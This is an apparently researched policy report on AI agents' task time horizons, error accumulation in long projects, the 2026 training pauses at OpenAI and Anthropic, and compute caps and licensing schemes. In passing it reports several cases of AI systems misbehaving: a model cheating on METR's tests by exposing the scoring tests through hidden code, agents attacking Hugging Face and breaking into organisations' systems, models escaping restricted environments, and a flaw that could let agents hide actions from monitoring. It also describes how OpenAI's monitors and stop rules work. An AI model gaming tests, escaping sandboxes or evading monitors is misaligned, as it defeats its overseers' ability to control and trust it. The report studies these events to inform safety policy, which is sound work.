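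The first four values come from METR (2026), which published them in January, before it corrected a mistake in its calculations. In those data, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The Mythos Preview figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

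METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, in which only five of the 228 take people that long. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

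Cheating makes the newest models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had run with the same agent software. In one task, it revealed the tests METR would use to score it by hiding code in its interim submissions. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Newsroom America summarises them in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

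### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so the ratio of the two is at most 0.19. A constant hazard would give a ratio of about 0.32. On the Weibull curve, a ratio of 0.19 or less corresponds to a κ of 0.7 or less, so the risk of failure appears to fall as the task goes on.

Mythos Preview alone is weak evidence for this, because a constant hazard and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours would imply a 50% horizon of 9.6 hours, which is inside METR's confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. But GPT-5 shows a similar gap between the two horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original values for that model as 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.18.

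Zhao pointed out that the apparent fall in risk may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's original 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. With unlimited retries and a reliable way to recognise success, it might complete two thirds of these tasks instead of half.

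The gap matters when someone divides up a long project. In the earlier example, a 160-hour project split into ten perfectly checked pieces of 16 hours took 20 attempts on average, or 320 hours' worth of human work. Split into about 52 pieces of 3.1 hours, each with an 80% success rate, the same project takes 65 attempts on average, or about 200 hours' worth. Smaller pieces waste much less effort, provided the project divides that finely and checking takes little work. Without checks, all 52 pieces would succeed together less than once in 100,000 tries.

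### A vending machine run by an agent

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. Backlund and Petersson tested this in *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It orders stock, sets prices and collects the cash. Each job is simple, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens, far more than the models could hold in memory at once.

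Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging a final net worth of about $2,200 across five runs. One person who played the game once finished with $844. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents lost track of orders or acted as if deliveries had arrived when they had not. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Agents rarely recovered from episodes like this.

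Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these failures and when a model's memory filled up, so forgetting was probably not the main cause. An agent can have all the information it needs and still misread its situation, then act on the mistake for weeks of simulated time.

Their company, Andon Labs, followed this in November 2025 with Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year. At release, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with about $5,500 from the same $500 start. Newer models were therefore much better at keeping a business going, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. A version called Arena, also described in *AutoVend* (2026), adds competing agents with one machine each.

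An agent with low earnings may have consistently followed a poor strategy all year rather than gone off course. *AutoVend*, a newer benchmark in which agents run vending machines at several sites, similarly notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no strategy. They gave each model a complete plan and a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn, the model had to look up the words it was given and add their numbers to a running total. Any failure would therefore come from carrying out the plan incorrectly.

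If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps without an error.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with a 50% chance of no error |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

An improvement of less than one percentage point in single-step accuracy can make the feasible task ten times longer. The illusion in the paper's title is that progress looks slow on single-step tests even while the tasks a model can complete are quickly getting longer.

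In the experiment, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, even for models that were nearly perfect at the first step. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models were reacting to their own errors, so they inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models had the same problem.

Models that reason at length before answering did not. They could also do far more steps in a single turn, and GPT-5 completed more than 1,000. This is a good reason not to apply older results on drifting agents to current ones. But the task was only arithmetic, and an agent that has misunderstood what its user wants may still reason carefully towards the wrong result.

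### A million steps without an error

Another way to prevent errors from spreading is to start fresh at every step and take a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system, MAKER, that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

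MAKER used new agents for each move. Each agent saw the current position and the rules for finding the next move, but none of the earlier mistakes. The agents proposed moves independently until one move was three votes ahead. The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs of confused reasoning.

A short calculation shows how effective voting can be. Suppose each vote is wrong with probability q, and a proposal wins when it is v votes ahead. Even if all the wrong votes agree with each other, the chance that the wrong move wins is

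1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − q) ÷ q)^v]

The table uses an illustrative q of 0.2%.

| Votes ahead needed | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle | Votes needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | practically zero | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 0.0004% | 1.5% | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 0.0000008% | 99% | 3.2 million |

Voting on every step triples the computation, but it makes success nearly certain on an otherwise hopeless task. Under a rate cap, a system already running at its limit could still finish the task this way, but it would take three times as long.

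The calculation assumes that the votes are independent. If most copies of a model make the same mistake in an unusual position, more votes will not correct it. A few moves in the experiment took many more rounds of voting than the others, which could be a sign of such shared errors, although the vote settled on a correct move each time.

The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide, because the position of the disks contains everything the next agent needs to know and the system had the correct method from the start. In a scientific project, the next researcher needs to know which ideas have failed and why, and nobody can supply a rule that gives the right next step.

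### Agents that worked for weeks

By early 2026, agents were completing some real projects of this length. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She also points to two much larger projects that AI agents wrote, a web browser and a C compiler.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the compiler project for about two weeks. Sixteen copies of Opus 4.6 worked in parallel through nearly 2,000 separate sessions, which cost about $20,000. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system. It still relied on an existing compiler, GCC, for part of the job, and towards the end new features often broke old ones.

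Each session started with an empty memory, so each agent left progress notes for the next. An agent reserved a job by creating a file named after it. The agents could also use GCC to check their work. When Linux failed to run, they could compile most of it with GCC and only some files with the new compiler to narrow down where the fault was.

The browser is a less convincing success. Cursor, which makes programming tools, ran hundreds of agents on it for nearly a week and got more than a million lines of code. But programmers who examined the published code found that many versions of it did not compile. Cursor said the agents needed periodic fresh starts to stop them drifting.

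These projects and the translation of Bun show that agents can keep making progress over days or weeks when they have good tests and a person sets up the process. They are poor evidence about projects without tests, and people are more likely to publish a success than a failure.

### How work carries over

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at once. For an agent, this includes its instructions, what it has done so far and the results it received. A project that outgrows the window needs another way to preserve its progress, such as external memory, which consists of notes, files or records outside the model that let later runs continue earlier work.

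| What carries the work over | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The current session, word for word | The oldest material, once the window is full |
| Summary | The main points, in little space | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| Notes and files | Details, for as long as someone keeps the file | Anything nobody wrote down, or that later agents fail to look up |
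| Tests | Requirements that a computer can check | Requirements nobody turned into a test, and the reasons for them |
| Successor agent | The project, with a fresh memory and perhaps a better model | Whatever the handover leaves out |

A long context window loses the least information, but it also preserves the agent's mistakes, which can encourage new ones. Starting a new session with a summary removes many of those mistakes, but agents can lose important facts when they repeatedly summarise their own summaries. If each round keeps 95% of the important facts, only 36% remain after 20 rounds. Even if each round keeps 99%, only 82% remain.

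Files avoid this gradual loss because an agent can return to the original. But the agent has to know that the file exists and when to open it, and a false statement in a file can mislead every agent that reads it. Agents can also use notes to pass each other methods that nobody authorised, as the agents that later attacked Hugging Face did.

Tests protect finished work better than notes do, because they work regardless of what an agent remembers or believes. An agent that breaks an old feature finds out when the test fails, even if it did not know the feature existed. Bad work can still pass tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows. An agent that games a test adds nothing useful, and later agents may build on its result.

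A successor agent can repair some of these losses by looking at the project without its predecessor's assumptions. But it can also repeat failed experiments unless someone recorded them. Code and test results are usually a good record of what works, but they rarely include everything the previous agent tried.

### Why code accumulates better than judgement

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a project and 10% of them are harmful. If checks catch 95% of the harmful changes, five remain. If they catch 30%, 70 remain, and later work may rely on any of them. This is probably the main reason an agent can keep adding to easily checked work without building on old mistakes.

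Training adds to the difference. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, has made models much better at coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers. Developers find it much harder to reward a good choice of research direction, because they may not know for months whether it was good.

In September, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a collection of conceptual arguments with ratings. The contest can be scored by timing the training, but scoring the arguments requires judgement. In the November update, models asked to rate philosophical arguments did worse than people. Models also designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

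According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents doing real research work at the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

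TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, compared with 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. So agents do not always do better at coding than at other work. Software that has to work inside a large existing system is difficult to build, and tests may not cover everything that can go wrong there. A flawed message or analysis may also pass as finished because nobody notices the flaw. TechRadar reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

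In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while a company's own experts might do the same task up to ten times faster. Naam thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. If he is right, a long project inside a company would need much more frequent checks than you would expect from METR's figures, and people would have to do many of them.

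### What a cap does to a long project

None of these limits depends directly on computing speed, so capping it does not change an agent's time horizon. If Carlini's agents had run ten times slower, they would have taken at most 20 weeks to write the compiler, with the same notes, tests and errors.

Experiments like Vending-Bench cannot show what else would change if an agent ran more slowly, because simulated time moves forward only when the agent acts. A slowed agent would earn the same amount in its simulated year as a faster one. A real vending machine would keep selling while the agent was thinking, and might be empty for days before the agent ordered more stock.

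The same problem affects an agent's memory. Suppose 1% of the facts in its notes change every day, and it needs one day of computing at full speed to check them all. The table shows how many entries are out of date by the time the agent finishes, even if it does nothing else.

| Slowdown factor (k) | Time to check all notes | Entries out of date at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10 days | 5% |
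| 100 | 100 days | 37% |

At k = 100, the agent could never have a reliable picture of its surroundings, however long it ran. A strict enough cap could therefore limit what an agent achieves in a fast-changing field such as trading or politics, though the agent could use its time better by checking only the facts it was about to rely on. The cap would matter much less for work on things that hardly change. For example, the C language gets a new standard only every several years, so a C compiler that took an agent almost four years to write would still be useful.

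## Whether the time gained is used

Governments and AI companies might use four extra years to make AI safer, or they might put the work off, whereas an agent that takes four years to write a compiler works on it the whole time. The EU's AI Act shows how long legislators spend on a difficult law, and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show how companies use a few weeks.

### The EU's timetable

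In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. The AI Act is a good example of this slowness.

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
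| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT | 4 years 3 months |
| August 2026 | The Commission can fine those developers | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into products that already need safety approval | 7 years 3 months |

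The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the first set of duties six days before they would have applied. The Commission had proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were not ready. The two years after the law entered into force were not enough for standards bodies and governments to prepare.

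This lateness would have mattered less if AI progress had been slower. At its average pace since 2019, METR's time horizon grew roughly 70-fold between the proposal and the law's entry into force. At a tenth of that pace, it would have grown by about half. During the EU's later 16-month postponement, AI would have advanced only as much as it now does in seven weeks.

But even with more time, legislators might have done less, because slower progress also delays the advances that persuade them to act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and the success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made them a central issue. If AI had advanced ten times more slowly, the EU might have passed the law before anyone saw much need for those rules.

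### What companies did with a few weeks

AI companies can stop much faster than governments can legislate, and in 2026 they did so several times.

| Company and time | What stopped | What led to it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face | Work resumed piece by piece, and many runs were still paused on 18 August |
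| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its newest models intended for release | The attack, and early evidence that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests | Several weeks |
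| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | No incident; Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first | At least six weeks |

None of these pauses stopped all AI development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued in August while the largest runs remained on hold.

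OpenAI used the summer to rebuild the environments in which it trains and tests models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it separated risky work from the internet and from other internal systems, and removed shared services that agents might exploit. It also expanded its monitoring, so that detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

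This 30-minute rule could do more than a modest speed cap. OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to act on the alert of 19 July. To keep the agents from reading the company's secrets before then, a cap would have had to slow them to slightly less than half their speed. The rule, if staff had followed it, would have stopped the agents more than two hours before they reached the first secret, even without a cap.

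About a month after OpenAI described its new defences, the configuration error let a research model reach the internet again. This time the company paused more of its work and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says they found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden them from its monitors.

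One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that Bun and many other programs use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February. The next seven months did not help Brotli's users, because nobody knew the fault was a security problem and no new version came out until after OpenAI reported it.

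OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. Three days earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about the risks like those used in aviation, but OpenAI described that as a goal it was still working towards. In eleven days OpenAI had time to find and repair particular faults, but not to develop a reliable way of showing that a model is safe to train.

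Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had checked the fixes by late October.

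### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay was different because the company chose it without an emergency. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes how the company is using the time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters. The clusters make it harder for hackers to steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works.

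Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He may extend it if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

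The pause probably delays AI progress by much less than six weeks. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged they will make up for some of the delay. In the AI Futures Project's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to that rule while AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

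Six weeks of security work can be valuable even if the pause barely slows AI progress. The next model's weights do not exist until training begins, so nobody can steal them in the meantime. If 100 additional people work on safety for six weeks, they contribute about 12 years of work. Much of the benefit comes from moving those people to safety work, though, and Anthropic could have done that without delaying anything.

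Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the whole announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough. It also released two new models on 9 November, so it did not have to delay sales. These are good reasons not to treat the announcement as proof of restraint. Amodei says independent evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic, and they might be able to check the dates and the work if their access extends that far.

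Competition limits how long a company will pause by itself. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Although the pauses had led to real repairs, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) ("New AIs are already too powerful to be released") reported a week later that employees of both companies were finding some unreleased models harder to control in internal tests.

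### When AI does the safety work

Unlike these pauses, a general rate cap would also slow the search for flaws. OpenAI stopped training but kept using AI for that search. If computing speed determined how long the search took, an 11-day search by AI agents would take 110 days at a slowdown factor of k = 10.

How much this matters depends on who does the safety work. Suppose AI takes one month at full speed to reach the next level of capability. During that month, people do h units of safety work and AI does a units. If a cap slows all AI by a factor of k, the step takes k months. People still do h units a month, but AI does only a ÷ k, so the total is

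k × (h + a ÷ k) = kh + a

At full speed the total was h + a. If s is the share of the safety work that people did at full speed, the slowdown multiplies the safety work per step of AI progress by

**gain = 1 + (k − 1) × s**

| Share of safety work done by people | Gain at k = 2 | Gain at k = 10 | Gain at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
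| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A tenfold slowdown in AI development allows ten times as much safety research per step of progress if people do all of that research. If AI does all of it under the same cap, the research also slows tenfold, and the amount done per step stays the same.

The cap can even reduce the amount of safety research done per step of AI progress. It slows progress by the full factor of k only if AI does all the work of developing better AI. Suppose people and AI take turns and each do half, so that a step lasting one month at full speed includes two weeks of human work. At k = 10, the step takes 5.5 months, rather than the ten it would take if AI did all the work. If AI also did all the safety research, at a tenth of its full speed, it would complete only 55% as much per step as it would without the cap.

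AI is doing a growing share of safety work. In August 2026, Anthropic described its AI agents that do alignment research. OpenAI expects models "to soon drive most security work", including defence against other models, and Anthropic is using Claude to help replace outside software with more secure versions of its own. If AI did 90% of safety work, a tenfold slowdown would increase the safety work done per step of AI progress tenfold if safety research were exempt, but less than twofold if it were slowed too.

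Exempting safety work would solve this problem, but research on controlling AI often also makes AI more capable. Anthropic's 14-day rule already exempts alignment, security and other safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work qualifies. A more limited option is to give safety work priority within the computing that is allowed. OpenAI did this in August, when it moved safety and alignment research into its new secure environments before other work.

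The formula also assumes that human and AI work add up, which is wrong if people have to check what AI produces. Suppose AI researchers produce 100 safety results in the month that one step takes, and people can check 20 of them. At k = 5, the step takes five months and the AI still produces 100 results, but people can check them all, so five times as much of the research is reliable enough to use. A slower pace would therefore still help if human judgement is the bottleneck. A cap stricter than k = 5 would not help further, because people could already check every result.

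A speed cap leaves defenders worse off against attackers it doesn't slow, such as human hackers, simple programs like the Morris worm, and anyone who evades the cap. A capped monitor watching a capped agent loses nothing, because the agent also takes longer over each action. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If that counted towards the cap, a system running at its limit would have to give up about a sixth of its speed to be monitored, and its operator would have a reason to monitor it less.

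### What builds up during a delay

Even if people use the time well, a slowdown can make a later failure worse by creating an overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods that would speed progress if the slowdown ended. In its criticism of Plan A, Forethought compares the overhang to building large structures out of dry tinder to study a fire outside a city. If the fire escapes, it spreads much faster than it would have before.

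Plan A's limits on software would begin in about 2030. The AI Futures Project expects compute to grow roughly fivefold a year until 2033, or about 100-fold in total, and then more slowly, by another 100-fold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. After the combined 10,000-fold increase, an explosion would therefore be 5⁴, or about 600, times faster than in 2030. The table shows how much of the explosion would be over by the time other countries responded, assuming that they needed three days and that the explosion would have taken a year in 2030.

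| Year the agreement collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion | Share of that time gone after three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1% |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 21% |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | All of it |

Forbidden algorithms would add to the overhang from chips. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms, and an international body would forbid those it considered too dangerous. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the forbidden algorithms at once. More countries and companies would also gain enough computing power for an explosion during the 2030s, and any of them might break the agreement first for fear that another was about to.

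The harm from the overhang depends on the risk people would otherwise have faced. Forethought points out that if an explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be more dangerous. But if the risk was only 10%, because shortages of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could create a danger that did not exist before. A delay also gives people time to learn more about alignment, and a decade of successful research might well outweigh the greater speed. If they postponed that research, they would face a faster explosion without the knowledge to offset it.

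The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either side broke the agreement, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

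Forethought doubts that this would work, because inspectors might take days to detect a violation, and by then the explosion could be over. The country that cheated could also defend its data centres or copy its models elsewhere before it lost them.

The third and most serious doubt is whether anyone would carry out the destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. The same reasoning would discourage China from destroying American data centres, since it would lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could rebuild everything, and by then these would make up most of the economy. The exchange would leave China weaker relative to the US as well. In the plan's 2040 scenario, China has a little over half as much compute as the US, but counting only the chips that both sides keep safely in storage, it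 would have a tenth as much. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval, which would remove the hesitation but require enormous trust in those systems.

Forethought's alternative is to limit hardware. Countries would ban new AI chips and chip factories, and then let software improve slowly. Far fewer chips would pile up, so a collapse would be less sudden.

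Limiting hardware has its own drawbacks. Developers with plenty of chips can build large models that reason in words people can read, but with fewer chips they would have to rely more on efficient designs whose reasoning may be unreadable. Better software is also easier to steal or copy than a data centre, so secret projects would benefit from it. Forethought is not sure which approach is safer overall and sympathises with Plan A, but would start by limiting hardware because that decision is easier to reverse. Countries that later wanted more chips could build them, but hardly any country would agree to destroy chips it already had.

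A rate cap on individual AI systems would not prevent an overhang of chips. Companies could keep buying chips to run more separate systems, each within the limit. When the cap ended, a company with 100 such systems could immediately connect them into a single system up to 100 times faster than the cap had allowed.

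## Rules that limit total work

A company under a rate cap can still add more systems and run each for longer, so a government that wanted to limit total work would need a different kind of rule. Alongside his rate cap, Aguirre proposes such a rule, a limit of 10^27 FLOP on the computation that goes into any AI output. That is more than was used to train any AI system that existed when he wrote. Other rules would make agents stop when a licence runs out, end each task at a fixed point, or clear agents' memory.

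### What counts towards 10^27 FLOP

Aguirre counts computation with a "compute causal graph", the trace described earlier of every computation that could have changed an output. For example, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP writes a report, and a second model, trained separately with another 10^26 FLOP, uses the report to write a plan. The plan's count is just over 2 x 10^26 FLOP, because training the first model differently could have changed the report and therefore the plan. If a person had rewritten the report before the second model used it, the trace would stop at the rewrite and the plan's count would be just over 10^26 FLOP.

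Under the rules in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to believe it made no difference. The count for a small model trained on a large model's outputs also includes the large model's training compute, so a developer could not lower the count by making a compact copy.

An agent that builds on its own earlier work adds to the same count with every step, so at a steady speed it reaches the limit after a predictable time.

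| Speed | Time to use 10^27 FLOP | Time left if training used half |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s (Aguirre's rate cap) | 116 days | 58 days |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 32 years | 16 years |

These figures apply the definitions literally. *Keep the Future Human* treats total computation as an imperfect but measurable stand-in for capability and risk, and does not present the limit as a maximum working life for agents. Its main chapter limits the compute behind any output, but the appendixes' example of how a government might introduce the limit applies 10^27 FLOP to training alone. Under that version, an agent's own work would not count towards the limit, so it could run forever.

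The wider reading still leaves room for a great deal of work. The translation of Bun took about 3.7 x 10^24 FLOP on the high estimate given earlier. If training had used half the allowance, the other half would cover 135 projects of that size. Agents doing them one after another at the same pace would take about four years. If each token took one trillion FLOP instead, they could continue for about 2,300 years.

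The same allowance would also permit more work every year. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by roughly a factor of three a year. If inference improved as quickly, regulators would have to cut the limit to about 10^26 FLOP within two years just to keep the permitted work constant. Aguirre's plan lets an international agency lower the limit for this reason.

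### Where the count breaks down

The appendixes do not define a significant human change. Rewriting an agent's plan presumably counts and only clicking "approve" does not, but most editing falls in between. Operators would want the most lenient test, because each qualifying change resets the count to the model's training compute. In the 58-day case, one such change every eight weeks would let the agent run indefinitely. But the person would have to change everything the agent carries forward, because a single untouched file would keep the trace intact.

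If the rule defined a substantial human contribution strictly, it would limit how much an agent could do between such contributions. That might be more useful than a fixed lifespan, but someone would have to judge which contributions qualified.

Notes passed to a new agent should include a count of the computation that produced them, because a different note could have led to a different output. But a text file does not show how much computation went into it. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, points out that one agent may retrieve another's stored results without knowing where they came from. A model can also be trained on solutions it found through long reasoning, and then produce them in a single step. Aguirre's definition counts the preparation of training data, so it covers this case, but only if the developer kept a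 record.

Complete records would create the opposite problem. An agent that read ten web pages, each written by a different model trained with 10^26 FLOP, would exceed the limit before it did any work of its own. Regulators would need an exemption for ordinary reading, and operators could then try to disguise notes as ordinary reading.

The last gap is that the limit applies to each output separately, so a thousand agents that never exchange anything could each use 10^27 FLOP. Osogami explains that the more separate copies work on a problem, the more likely one of them is to find a solution or a dangerous shortcut. If each copy had a 1% chance of finding the shortcut, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent copies found it. The appendixes also leave out trained models that people discard, so a laboratory could train 20 versions, have its staff pick the best and count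 only that one.

### Three other ways to set a limit

Total work is useful work per FLOP multiplied by computing speed, added up over time. Licences, deadlines and memory clearing affect different parts of that formula.

| Rule | What it limits | Useful work it would block | What inspectors must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered licences | Speed × time, added up over all licensed chips | Large projects that lose their licence halfway, and services that stop because a renewal is late | Every chip has an accurate meter and nobody can forge a licence |
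| Fixed-term tasks | The running time of each task | Work without a natural end, such as maintaining software or monitoring patients | A new task is not the old one under another name |
| Memory clearing | How much earlier work an agent can build on | Research that draws on years of results, and assistants that learn what a person needs | No usable copy survives anywhere |

### Licences that run out

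A metered licence allows a chip to perform a set number of operations, after which it stops until someone renews the licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives a detailed design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would spread thousands of small security circuits across each chip, all of them controlling logic that the chip needs. Renewal takes four steps:

1. Each circuit generates a random number that it will use only once.
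2. The chip's owner sends the number to the licensing authority.
3. The authority uses a secret key to create a licence that works only for that number.
4. The circuit checks the licence and adds a fixed amount to its remaining allowance.

The chip switches itself off by default when it has no licence, because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a hidden machine with no internet connection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that an owner could block a stop signal, but could not keep the chip running by blocking a licence.

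Licences can limit total computation, which Aguirre's rule does not. If an authority issued licences for 10^28 FLOP and then stopped, all licensed chips together could perform no more than that, however their owners divided them into systems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also predicts that licensing will hold up better than limits on cluster size if developers learn to spread training over many sites, because each chip has its own meter wherever it is.

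But a licence is tied to a chip, so an agent that used up one chip's allowance could move to another chip with some left. One dangerous project might therefore take a large share of a modest total. Combining licences with a count for each output would address the main weakness of each.

A licence that renews automatically does not limit total work. By Aguirre's rough conversion, an H100 running for a week needs a licence for about 6 x 10^20 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, with only 1,000 security circuits in each, would need 100 million licences a week. Computers would have to issue them, so people would have to decide on whole projects or companies. If officials approved every request, total work would grow as it does now.

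If governors could refuse any request, they would have great power over companies and other countries. *Keep the Future Human* suggests requiring signatures from several governors, for example three out of five, so that none could decide alone.

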